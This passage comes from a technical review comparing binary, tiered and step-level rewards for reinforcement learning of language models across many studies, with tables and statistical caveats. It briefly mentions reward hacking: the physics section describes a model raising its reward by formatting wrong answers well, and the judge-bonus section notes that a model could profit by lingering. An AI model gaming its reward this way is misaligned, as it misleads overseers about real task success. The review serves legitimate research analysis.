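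| Benchmark (pass@256) | Starting model | GRPO | NAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Math-Beyond | 39.8% | 33.7% | 35.9% |
| AMC 2023 | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

The gains on the two AIME tests amount to three questions on one and two on the other. On Math-Beyond, NAPO still solved fewer problems than the starting model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method helped on some benchmarks but did worse than GRPO on AIME 2025.

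Penalizing every wrong answer equally does not work as well. With an advantage of −0.1 for every answer in an all-wrong group, pass@256 on AIME 2024 was 17.5 points lower than with NAPO. The graded penalties seem to matter, although Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained each model only once and repeated only the tests.

Another remedy keeps the binary reward but makes the problem easier. *Reinforcement Learning With Hints* describes POPE, which gives the model the beginning of a correct solution in half of its attempts. The model can then succeed by finishing the solution, and GRPO reinforces the part it wrote. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached a pass@1 of 53.1 percent with POPE and 49.6 percent with ordinary GRPO. Pass@16 was only about a point higher with POPE (82.6 versus 81.4 percent), so POPE mostly improved reliability on this test.

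### Why the warm-up worked on the puzzles

A pass-rate warm-up took Qwen3-4B-Instruct from no successes to complete mastery of HAS, while Li and colleagues' similar schedule brought no lasting gain in ordinary code training. The obvious difference is the starting success rate, since the model in the code training already produced plenty of successes for the binary reward to reinforce. The video results also fit this explanation, since the two rewards produced similar results on mazes but very different results on FlowFree.

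But a low starting success rate does not guarantee that a smoother reward will help. PREPEND started at zero and stayed there, as did the quotation in Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues' pass-rate run also left hundreds of training problems unsolved, even though it could earn partial credit for them. That run never switched to a binary reward, so it resembles the pass-rate run that stalled on HAS. However, the two-stage run did switch, and it still did not outperform the binary reward.

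Short experiments can miss a benefit of this kind. The HAS run would have counted as a failure if it had been stopped 400 steps after the switch. But training length explains less than this suggests, because Li and colleagues continued for 512 updates after their warm-up, and each update used more outputs than a step in DELTA.

Those outputs were spread differently across problems. In the 450 steps before the jump on HAS, the model wrote about 345,000 programs, all for puzzles that share one method. In ordinary code training, each problem got about 150 attempts after the warm-up. If an unsolved problem needs an algorithm that few others use, those attempts are nearly all the practice the model gets with that algorithm. On HAS, a lucky success on one puzzle makes success more likely on the other 741. The gains from training only on hard problems and the interference between easy and hard problems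 in mixed training also suggest that the make-up of the training set matters.

Even within a narrow family of tasks, partial credit needs to reward progress towards a full solution. A program that can follow a sequence from the start of a tape needs one more idea to find it anywhere on the tape. But learning to add colours to the wrong end of a tape doesn't prepare a model for PREPEND. In Li and colleagues' code training, partial credit often went to programs whose method could never pass every test.

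The most plausible account is that a warm-up helps when the model produces almost no full solutions for the binary reward to reinforce, partial success is a step toward full success, and the model gets enough attempts at the same missing idea. The evidence comes from comparing experiments that also differ in many other ways, including the model, the programming language and the quality of the tests. Mixing the HAS puzzles into an ordinary code dataset, with the number of attempts per puzzle held fixed, would help separate the effect of a narrow training set from that of partial credit.

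## Experiments in tool use, agents, question answering and physics

A reward can have two levels, three or many. In one set of customer-service experiments, a single middle level brought nearly all the benefit of a fully graded reward. In other tasks, further levels helped, made no difference or did harm.

### Three levels instead of two

An agent is a model that works on a task over several turns by calling tools, such as a program that looks up an order. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, trained Qwen3-14B as a customer-service agent for an online shop, using τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. After each conversation, a program checks whether the shop's database is in the correct state.

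The binary reward is 1 if the final database is correct and 0 otherwise. The graded reward rises with the share of required changes the agent made, and a three-level version reduces it to 0, 0.5 or 1. For each of five random seeds, Zhou and colleagues collected 48 conversations, six on each of eight tasks, and trained a separate copy of the model on them under each reward. Differences in training data therefore cannot explain differences in results between the rewards. The table shows the share of required database changes that each copy got right on 19 new tasks, with four attempts at each.

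| Reward | Average score | Change from start |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.522 | |
| Binary | 0.484 | −0.038 |
| Three levels | 0.560 | +0.038 |
| Graded | 0.563 | +0.041 |

The three-level reward kept 96 percent of the graded reward's lead over the binary one (0.076 of 0.079). Much of this is because a group can't produce an update when all its attempts get the same reward. About 65 percent of groups had mixed rewards under the binary reward, compared with about 90 percent under the graded reward. Once a middle level separates partial successes from the other attempts, finer levels only rank the partial successes.

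The 96 percent figure is less precise than it looks. On individual seeds, the three-level copy finished anywhere from 0.078 below the graded copy to 0.055 above it, and these differences happened to cancel when averaged. The three-level copy's advantage over the binary reward is better supported, since it scored higher on all five seeds.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the binary reward harms the model, but the evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence that partial credit is better. The copy trained on the binary reward fell below the starting model on four of five seeds, and a split at least that lopsided in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in five. A lack of usable groups would explain slow progress but not a decline. Test scores are also noisy, moving by 0.04 to 0.16 when Zhou and colleagues retested four of the trained copies. They give a 95 percent interval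 of 0.009 to 0.149 for the graded reward's lead over the binary one.

The score also resembles the graded reward, so it could favour the copy trained on that reward. But the ranking was the same on full task success. The graded copy completed 40.3 percent of tasks, the starting model 36.7 percent and the binary copy 35.1 percent.

Each copy received only one round of training on its batch. After that, the copies would have collected different conversations, and the comparison would no longer have isolated the effect of the reward. The experiment therefore shows which reward gives the better first step, but not what performance each would reach after a long run.

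### Credit for one turn or for every turn

GRPO normally applies the same advantage to every turn of an attempt. In the customer-service tasks, concentrating the advantage on the turns that made visible progress removed most of the graded reward's benefit. The score fell from 0.563 to 0.510, below the starting model's 0.522.

To exchange an item, the agent has to look up the customer, retrieve the order, find the replacement product and record the exchange. A successful attempt takes five to eight steps, but only the last one changes the database. In 98 percent of attempts, all the measurable progress therefore came from a single turn. When that turn gets all the credit, the model learns from a successful conversation to record an exchange, but not to make the lookups that supply the order and product numbers.

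Zhou and colleagues also tested giving the concentrated credit to randomly chosen turns. If the harm came from crediting the wrong turns, this should have lowered the score, but the random version scored 0.513 over four seeds. They conclude that the harm comes from leaving most of the necessary steps without credit, regardless of which turns receive it. With so few seeds, they cannot rule out a modest benefit from choosing the turns better, since the interval for the difference runs from −0.07 to +0.10.

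Concentrating the credit also reduced its total, because the standard method gives each turn the full advantage instead of dividing it among the turns. A limit on update size offset this, but Zhou and colleagues controlled for it directly in a second experiment by keeping the total credit fixed while widening its spread. They trained ToolACE-2-8B, a tool-use model, on another benchmark with 20 seeds.

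| Turns that receive credit | Task success compared with crediting every turn |
|---|---|
| One | −4.8 points |
| About three, whose effects the checker can see | −1.7 points |
| Every tool call, usually five or six | +1.0 point (within the margin of error) |

Giving every turn the full advantage, as GRPO normally does, added another 3.3 points. Breadth and total credit therefore both mattered.

In a small artificial task, concentrating credit on particular steps did better only when the checker could verify about 80 percent of the necessary steps. By the same measure, the customer-service checker verifies about 15 percent and the second benchmark's checker about 40 percent. A reward's levels can therefore be useful for scoring a whole attempt even when the checker cannot identify which steps earned them.

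### More levels for applications and tool calls

An attempt at building a web application can partly succeed in more ways than an attempt at changing a few database fields. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Ling-3.0-Flash, a 124-billion-parameter model, to write interactive web pages. They first trained it on example answers from other models, then compared two rewards under GRPO.

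Their binary reward is 1 only if an application meets every item on a list of functional requirements. The graded reward starts with basic checks and gives 0 to an unreadable answer or one with serious code errors, and 0.1 to code that would fail when run. An application that passes these checks earns

reward = 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − P)

where P adds up the penalties for unmet requirements, with a limit just below 1. A missing core feature costs 0.35 and a badly implemented rule 0.12. An application with both faults earns 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.53 ≈ 0.62, whereas the binary reward gives it nothing. Three missing core features already reach the limit, so the reward cannot distinguish bad applications from still worse ones.

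On MiniAppBench, a test of interactive web pages, the model passed 26.85 percent of tasks before reinforcement learning, 27.00 percent after training with the binary reward and 33.00 percent after training with the graded one. The pass rate reached 41.25 percent when Jin and colleagues also directed stronger updates at the code responsible for each fault, but this addition changes how credit is distributed within an output, not the number of reward levels.

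The starting success rate alone does not explain why the binary reward achieved so little. If every request had a 27 percent chance of success, only about 8 percent of groups of eight would have identical rewards. The training requests were probably harder than those of the benchmark, or their requirements stricter.

The choice of requests may also have favoured the graded reward. Jin and colleagues selected 3,626 requests from a pool of 55,000, partly because the model's attempts at them differed in quality. On some of these requests, every attempt could be incomplete and the graded reward would still score some higher than others. They also trained with a single random seed, although each benchmark score is an average over eight test runs.

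This experiment compares two reward levels with many, so it cannot show whether three would have been enough. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, three levels did much worse than six on a task where models receive a request in Spanish and must call the right software tool, usually with Spanish arguments. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using the checkpoint that did best on separate validation data.

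| Training | Arguments in the right language | Whole call correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| GRPO, three levels | 61.3% | 43.3% |
| GRPO, six levels | 72.2% | 51.0% |
| GRPO, separate scores for arguments | 74.0% | 55.3% |
| Supervised training on correct calls | 79.1% | 67.4% |

Besides being coarse, the three-level reward can rank attempts in the wrong order. It gives +2 to a fully correct call, 0 to a call whose only listed fault is the language of its arguments, and −1 to everything else. A call in the right language with one wrong value therefore earns less than a call with only the language fault. About a fifth of the starting model's calls were in the right language but not fully correct, so the reward may often have misranked attempts. The six-level reward both corrects the order and adds levels, and either change could account for its 7.7-point gain.

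The last refinement added 4.3 points. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 235 requests, which would give each score a margin of error of about six points, so this gain is less certain than the overall trend.

None of the three GRPO runs matched supervised training, in which the model imitates correct calls. Even GRPO after a round of supervised training reached only 61.3 percent. The paper concludes that structured rewards do not fundamentally raise the ceiling set by supervised training. However, these scores come from the best checkpoints of finite runs, and the ranking depended on how long the models trained. With a fixed training budget, GRPO led supervised training by 51.5 to 40.4 percent. In a separate comparison in the paper, GRPO with the argument-level reward scored 66.9 percent, which would nearly close the gap.

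Supervised training also lowered the model's score on English mathematics problems from 70.8 to 62.2 percent, while GRPO left it at 70.4. Imitation may be a more direct way to teach a model to copy a request's language into a tool call, since the model does not have to discover a correct call by chance.

### When extra levels make little difference

Extra reward levels help only if a model's attempts reach different levels. Zhou and colleagues found no clear difference between their training methods with Qwen3-4B, which completed the necessary chain of steps in only 24 percent of attempts, compared with about 70 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model. They also found no clear difference on a set of telecom tasks, where the graded reward had too few intermediate values to separate the attempts.

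A comparison can also come out level because gains and losses cancel. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with the help of a search engine and a Python interpreter. The binary reward requires an exact match with the reference answer, after minor clean-up. The graded reward is the F1 score, which measures how many words the two answers share:

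F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the reference answer, and R is the share of words in the reference answer that appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "New York City" and the model answers "New York", then P = 1, R = 2/3 and F1 = 0.8.

Exact-match accuracy averaged 48.2 percent across five benchmarks with the graded reward and 48.0 percent with the binary one. The graded reward raised accuracy on factual questions, from 40.4 to 41.6 percent on HotpotQA and from 21.1 to 22.9 percent on MuSiQue, whose questions require the model to combine several facts. It lowered accuracy on arithmetic problems and questions about financial tables. Word overlap with the reference answer is a poor measure of progress on these tasks, because a wrong answer of "12.6 million" gets half credit when the correct answer is "12.5 million".

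The training algorithm may have reduced the need for partial credit. Kumar and colleagues used PPO, which trains a second network to predict the chance of success. When the predicted chance is above zero, a failed attempt gets a negative advantage, even if every other attempt at the question also fails. GRPO would produce no update when all attempts fail. Without the same comparison under GRPO, it is unclear how much this difference mattered.

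The same pair of rewards can also affect two models differently. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed two to eight paragraphs from long documents and trained models to put them back in order. The graded reward is the share of paragraphs placed correctly, provided the model uses each one exactly once. The sparse reward is 1 for a perfect order and 0 otherwise.

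The sparse and graded rewards are identical for two paragraphs, since an order that uses both is either entirely right or entirely wrong. With more paragraphs they diverge quickly. A random order is entirely right one time in 24 for four paragraphs and one time in 40,320 for eight, but under the graded reward a random order of eight still earns 0.125 on average. Training started with two missing paragraphs and worked up to eight, so the model had early successes to learn from even under the sparse reward.

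Xiao and colleagues measured the effect on RULER, a set of other long-text tasks. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 58.8 to 67.1 with the graded reward and did about as well with the sparse one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a model built for very long inputs, rose from 68.9 to 72.2 with the graded reward but performed much worse with the sparse one. Xiao and colleagues suspect that rare rewards made its training unstable.

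Qwen was also fragile under the graded reward. When Xiao and colleagues trained it on 5,000 documents that all had the same number of missing paragraphs, its score fell to between 64.7 and 65.8, below its starting score. LLaMA improved under the same conditions. The sparse reward may therefore have exposed a weakness in Qwen's training that other changes could also expose.

### When extra levels do harm

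The clearest case for a binary reward comes from *Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026), which trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, on 2,268 physics problems. The binary reward checks only the final answer. The graded reward combines a score for the answer with terms for answer format, consistent units, well-formed symbols and respect for conservation laws, and limits the total to between −1 and 1.

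Yang compared the rewards after 60 training steps, using the same random seed. The first four benchmarks in the table have open-ended questions, and a language model judged the answers. The last is multiple choice.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Binary reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| PhysOlym-A (olympiad problems) | 8.0% | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 39.3% | 45.4% | 40.5% |
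| PhysUniBench | 35.3% | 37.0% | 37.7% |
| PhyX, 1,000 questions | 73.7% | 78.0% | 78.3% |

According to Yang, the binary reward does better because the graded reward's extra terms favor some wrong answers over others. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are wrong, and half earn a small bonus for good formatting. However small the bonus, the graded reward gives the formatted answers advantages of +1 and the others −1, as if the formatted ones were correct. The model can therefore increase its reward by formatting wrong answers well.

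This explanation is plausible, but Yang did not test the terms one at a time, so a different term could be responsible. Training with the binary reward can also improve formatting, since an answer must be marked in a particular way to earn the reward. Yang inspected 30 problems that the model solved only after training and found that one recurring improvement was that the model now gave a marked final answer. Under the binary reward, though, good formatting earns reward only when the answer is right.

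The gaps on the olympiad problems (6.4 points) and OlympiadBench (4.9 points) are more reliable than the largest gap, 8.9 points on PhysReason. Yang trained the binary version with three seeds, and its scores had standard deviations of 1.7 points on the olympiad problems, 1.5 on OlympiadBench and 6.4 on PhysReason. The comparison has only one run of the graded version, so how much its scores vary is unknown.

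The training set also favored the binary reward. Yang removed problems that the model always or never solved, about 22 percent of the total, and partial credit can help most on the ones it never solved.

An undated blog post, *Binary Beats Tiered*, provides weaker evidence in the same direction. In it, a model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 35.9 percent on grade-school mathematics with a binary reward and 33.2 percent with a tiered one. Each score came from a single run, and changing the seed alone could move the score by about four points.

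### Comparing unlike studies

The table collects the main comparisons. A positive difference means that the reward with more levels did better.

| Task | Starting score | Rewards compared | Difference | Training seeds, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 52.2% | Two levels and three | +7.6 points | 5 |
| Customer service | 52.2% | Two levels and graded | +7.9 points | 5 |
| Web applications | 26.9% | Two levels and graded | +6.0 points | 1 |
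| Multilingual tool calls | 32.3% | Three levels and six | +7.7 points | |
| Multilingual tool calls | 32.3% | Six levels and argument scores | +4.3 points | |
| Question answering | 28% without tools | Two levels and graded | +0.2 points | 3 for the binary reward |
| Document order, LLaMA | 58.8 | Two levels and graded | About 0 | |
| Document order, Qwen | 68.9 | Two levels and graded | Clearly positive | |
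| Physics olympiad problems | 8.0% | Two levels and graded | −6.4 points | 1 |
| Grade-school mathematics | About 25% | Two levels and tiered | −2.7 points | 1 |

Starting scores do not predict which reward did better in these experiments. The binary reward did better on the olympiad problems, which had the lowest starting score, and partial credit did better on customer service, which had the highest starting percentage. This is only a rough test, because the starting scores come from test tasks. The share of uniform groups in training would be more informative.

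A distinction based on what the extra levels measure fits the results somewhat better. Credit helped when it went to parts of a finished task, such as database changes, working features and correct arguments, but not when it went to neat formatting or numbers that look similar to the right one, which can accompany a completely wrong answer. The code experiments are an exception, because a plain pass-rate reward brought no dependable gain even though passing most of a program's tests is also part of the finished task. With so few studies, it is also easy to find a distinction that fits after the results are known.

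The results are enough to reject a general rule that smoother rewards are better than sparse ones, or that they are worse. In the question-answering experiment, the effect of the smoother reward varied with the kind of question even though the model, the algorithm and both rewards stayed the same, so different training methods cannot explain the variation.

Averaging the differences across these studies would mean little, because the studies use different measures, algorithms and amounts of training. The customer-service score is a share of database changes, while the physics score is a share of problems solved. The customer-service agent received one round of training and the physics model 60 steps. The results also do not show how many reward levels are enough. Only the customer-service and tool-call studies compare rewards at more than two degrees of granularity, and the tool-call study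 changed the order of the outcomes along with the number of levels.

In the experiments on web applications, tool calls, document order and physics, the better reward was the one the researchers used in their main system. They may have adopted it because it worked better, or they may have spent more effort making it work, which could have biased the comparison.

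## Rewards for steps within an answer, compared at equal compute

Process rewards score each step of an answer separately, so a wrong solution can receive reward for good early steps and most of its penalty at the step where it went wrong. This makes the reward less sparse within each answer, though not necessarily across outputs.

Some of the early evidence for process rewards came from judging answers, not from reinforcement learning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models trained on labels for each step were better at picking the best of 500 solutions than models trained on labels for whole solutions. But using a reward model that picks better solutions does not guarantee a better-trained model. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, as answers get longer, learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from steps. The proof assumes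 that the data cover good behaviour well enough, which may not hold on problems the model almost never solves.

Some rewards that researchers call process rewards give the whole answer one graded score instead of crediting each step separately. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, checked each step of a solution against a reference solution, then rewarded the whole answer with the share of steps that matched. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with this reward scored 63.7 percent on grade-school mathematics, compared with 53.8 percent with a binary reward. But training with a mixture of 10 percent step score and 90 percent binary reward gave 49.3 percent, lower than either reward alone. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain much of these differences.

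### Scoring a step by finishing the answer many times

A Monte-Carlo reward needs no labels for steps. It stops an answer partway, lets the current model finish it several times, and counts how many of the continuations end correctly. With K continuations from a partial answer s, the estimated chance of success is

V(s) = (1/K) · (R₁ + … + R_K)

where each R is 1 for a correct ending and 0 for a wrong one. The credit for a step is V after the step minus V before it.

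Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and one of its wrong answers has six parts.

| | Before part 1 | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 | After 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit for the part | | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |

The mistake is in part 4. The credits add up to −0.5, which is the final reward of 0 minus the starting chance of success of 0.5. This is potential-based shaping with the chance of success as the potential, so it redistributes credit within an answer without changing what counts as a good answer. It can also help the model learn from some groups in which every answer got the same reward, because a continuation may succeed even when every full answer failed. If no continuation succeeds either, all the values are zero and the model still learns nothing.

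Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, replaced PPO's second network with these estimates. They found that the network ranked alternative steps barely better than chance. When they trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, their method beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO. It reached the best accuracy of those methods in as little as a third of the wall-clock time, although each round of training was usually slower.

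### What the continuations cost

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion about compute. They cut each answer at five points and sampled four continuations from each cut. If the cuts are evenly spaced, the 20 continuations average about half an answer in length, so scoring one answer takes about as many tokens as writing ten more. Scoring would then use ten elevenths of all tokens, or 91 percent, which is the share that Singh and colleagues measured.

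The researchers gave every method the same budget, measured in both generated tokens and hours of training time. They preregistered each study's hypotheses and main comparisons. The project took 1,668 runs on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Most step-reward experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B with a budget of 12.25 million tokens and measured accuracy on 200 mathematics problems.

After the same number of updates, the Monte-Carlo reward was 1.5 points ahead of ordinary GRPO with a binary reward. With the same number of tokens, it was 14.3 points behind, because those tokens allowed only 50 updates, compared with 584 for ordinary GRPO. With the same training time, it was 7.8 points behind. This gap is smaller than the one at equal tokens because a GPU can generate continuations in large batches and doesn't have to train on them. Only the comparison at equal tokens was a preregistered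 main test.

Using fewer continuations helped. The table shows the difference from ordinary GRPO, in percentage points, over 12 random seeds.

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens | Updates within budget | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

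Step credit added less than two points even in the equal-updates column, which doesn't count the compute used for continuations. This fits Vastola and Rajan's learning-time model, in which sparsity in time does much less harm than sparsity across outputs.

The size of the deficit depends on the setup. Answers were limited to 380 tokens, and 73 percent of the starting model's answers hit that limit, so in every run the model had to learn, among other things, to finish within it. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens fell to 6.6 points. Singh and colleagues also let several versions train for as long as ordinary GRPO took to use up its token budget. The version with four continuations was then 3.3 points behind. The version with one was 1.1 points behind, with a 95 percent interval from −2.8 to +0.5, so it may not have been worse at all.

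The two studies used different recipes, which may be why they disagree. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled nine continuations at every reasoning step and started from models already fine-tuned on the task. Singh and colleagues' imitation of that method took four optimizer steps on each batch and finished 1.1 points behind ordinary GRPO at equal training time. In small pilots, reusing samples in this way raised the Monte-Carlo reward's accuracy by 7.7 points at equal tokens and lowered ordinary GRPO's by 5.9. Reusing samples could therefore favour step credit over the binary reward, and using fresh samples could do the opposite.

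Singh and colleagues also tried a step reward without continuations, in which a simple regression on the model's internal activations predicts the chance of success. Its better version scored 0.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO at equal tokens. But fitting the regression made training about a quarter slower, and at equal training time it scored 0.7 points lower than GRPO.

### Why a well-aligned gradient was not enough

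Before a full training run, a researcher can check whether a reward pushes the model in the right direction. A step reward can produce updates that no weighting of whole answers could. Singh and colleagues isolated this part of the update and compared it with an independent estimate of the direction that raises accuracy. The average cosine between the two was 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When they shuffled the step credits within each answer, the cosine fell to about zero, so the reward was crediting useful steps.

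Training did not improve to match. In a separate study with a higher learning rate and equal numbers of updates, a small amount of step credit left accuracy within 3 points of ordinary GRPO's, and a large amount lowered it by 12.4 points. During a run with the large amount, the cosine stayed above 0.96 while accuracy fell from 25 to 12 percent. The model had moved about 30 times as far from its starting point as it did with small amounts. The large amount probably pushed the model too far in a direction that helped only for small updates.

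The cosine also leaves out noise and cost. A second test includes noise:

efficiency = (average of u · h)² / (average of |u|²)

Here u is the update and h is the estimated gradient of accuracy. The Monte-Carlo reward was 1.56 times as efficient as ordinary GRPO per update, but only 0.145 times as efficient per token. The per-token figures ranked the three versions correctly, but they overpredicted accuracy during training for all five step rewards that Singh and colleagues checked, by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average. These errors are as large as the gains a researcher would hope to detect. The test describes one small step from the starting model, while training takes hundreds of steps with a different optimizer, and the model changes along the way.

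### Choosing problems near 50 percent

Singh and colleagues gained more by choosing which problems to train on. In each round, their filter predicted the model's chance of solving each of 24 candidate problems. It kept the six with predictions closest to one half, where uniform groups are rarest, and two others chosen at random. Filtering takes one pass over the candidates and generates no tokens.

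Singh and colleagues report that, for the same number of tokens, the filter raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy by 1.7 points and Qwen2.5-1.5B's by 0.8. At equal training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. Both gains held up on new seeds and new problems, and choosing at random from the same candidates did not reproduce them. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same range of problems.

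At the standard learning rate, the filter raised the share of groups with both right and wrong answers by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting, but accuracy rose in only some of them. Avoiding uniform groups therefore does not explain where the filter worked. It helped mainly where the model was likely to fail most of the candidate problems, so that aiming for a success rate of one half meant choosing easier ones. This rule correctly predicted the results of five of six further tests, although four of those five predictions were of no gain.

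The filter's gain also came mostly from faster learning. In one study on Qwen3-0.6B, its lead fell from 1.9 points to 0.5 when training continued to twice the budget. In another study, doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO raised its accuracy by 1.9 points and erased the filter's advantage. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary GRPO came within half a point of the filter when its learning rate started at double the usual value and fell to zero.

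### Step scores from a separate model

A language model can also judge progress directly. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a language model grade an attempt on a 20-level scale. The score is the average of all the grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each, rather than the single most likely grade. This makes the scores fine-grained, with almost no ties.

They used these scores to train a robot-control model on one simulated task, involving ketchup. The judge estimated from frames of each attempt how much of the task was complete, and they added this estimate to the usual reward at every step. Training without the judge took about 1.8 times as many steps to reach success rates between 20 and 60 percent. After 1.5 million steps, the average success rate over five seeds was 76 percent with the judge and 69 percent without it.

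The higher final score is suggestive, but it comes from one task and a finite run. The method's bonus is based on the level of progress rather than the change in it, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not apply. The model could earn more by lingering near the end. By default, Kwok and colleagues add the bonus only to successful attempts, which limits this risk.

The gain was much smaller on MATH, a set of competition problems. Qwen3-8B needed about 10 percent fewer updates to reach a given accuracy, over three seeds. The judge compared the reasoning of whole answers, and each answer got a single score, so the experiment tested smoothing across outputs.

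Both results are measured in training steps, which don't include the judge's compute. On MATH, each update used 64 groups of 16 answers, and the ranking method compares at least 16 pairs per group, so a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, makes more than 1,000 comparisons per update. A 10 percent reduction in updates may not save enough compute to offset this. The saving in the robot result is larger and could more easily offset the judge's compute, but Kwok and colleagues do not report a comparison at equal compute.

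### Sparse rewards for the teacher, dense signals for the student

Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, propose using each kind of reward on a different model. A large model, the teacher, first learns from a binary reward, since it is more likely to find correct answers by itself. A smaller model, the student, then learns from the teacher in two stages. It begins by imitating the teacher's answers. After that it writes its own, and every token earns

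β · log(teacher's probability of the token / student's probability of the token)

where β sets the scale. A token that the teacher considers twice as likely as the student does earns 0.69β, and one it considers half as likely earns −0.69β. This signal is dense in time and available for every answer, right or wrong.

The table shows results for a student with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Training | Accuracy on MATH |
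|---|---|
| GRPO on the student | 75.9% |
| GRPO on the student, about four times the compute | 76.1% |
| 8-billion-parameter teacher without reinforcement learning | 71.5% |
| 1.7-billion-parameter teacher after reinforcement learning | 76.5% |
| 8-billion-parameter teacher after reinforcement learning | 79.3% |
| 14-billion-parameter teacher after reinforcement learning | 78.6% |

Using a teacher the same size as the student is the best test of the dense signal itself, and it improved on direct GRPO by only 0.6 points, less than the margin of error. Most of the gain therefore came from what a stronger teacher had learned. A larger teacher did not help without reinforcement learning. The ranking was the same with Llama models and in code generation.

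Training the student through the 8-billion-parameter teacher took about four times the compute of direct GRPO, plus 1.5 million teacher outputs. The longer GRPO run shows that extra compute on the student alone would not have closed the gap. Still, Sang and colleagues limit their claim to how best to use scarce problems with checkable answers.

After this training, a binary reward became useful to the student again. In a version that held back half the problems, GRPO on those problems raised the student from 75.4 to 78.5 percent, while the same amount of training on problems it had already seen reached only 75.7 percent. As with the warm-up on the HAS puzzles, training began with a dense signal, and a sparse reward then brought further gains.

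### What carries over to tiered rewards

Most tiered rewards, such as a pass rate or a count of correct database changes, take almost no extra compute to calculate, so the objection that continuations use too much compute doesn't apply to them. Partial credit from a judging model is an exception because every score uses compute.

Comparing runs after the same number of updates can still be unfair, sometimes to partial credit. In the *Magistral* experiment, the binary reward left more groups to discard. If Mistral generated new groups to replace them, the binary run used more tokens, which could explain part of its small lead. When Singh and colleagues tested DAPO's method of replacing discarded groups and counted the discarded ones against the budget, DAPO's method finished 1.8 points behind ordinary GRPO.

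Tuning matters just as much, because a tiered reward produces updates from more groups and changes the size of those updates, which can act like a higher learning rate. If doubling the learning rate under a binary reward gives the same improvement, the extra reward levels were not needed. Few comparisons of binary and graded rewards include that check.

Small fixed budgets can't show which reward has the higher ceiling either. In Singh and colleagues' main comparison, an ordinary GRPO run took less than half a GPU-hour, while the longest run that Khatri and colleagues used to test a fitted sigmoid curve took 100,000 GPU-hours. One model had 50 updates and the other had 584, so the 14-point gap between them mostly reflects how much training each had. The Monte-Carlo reward's ceiling could be higher, lower or the same.
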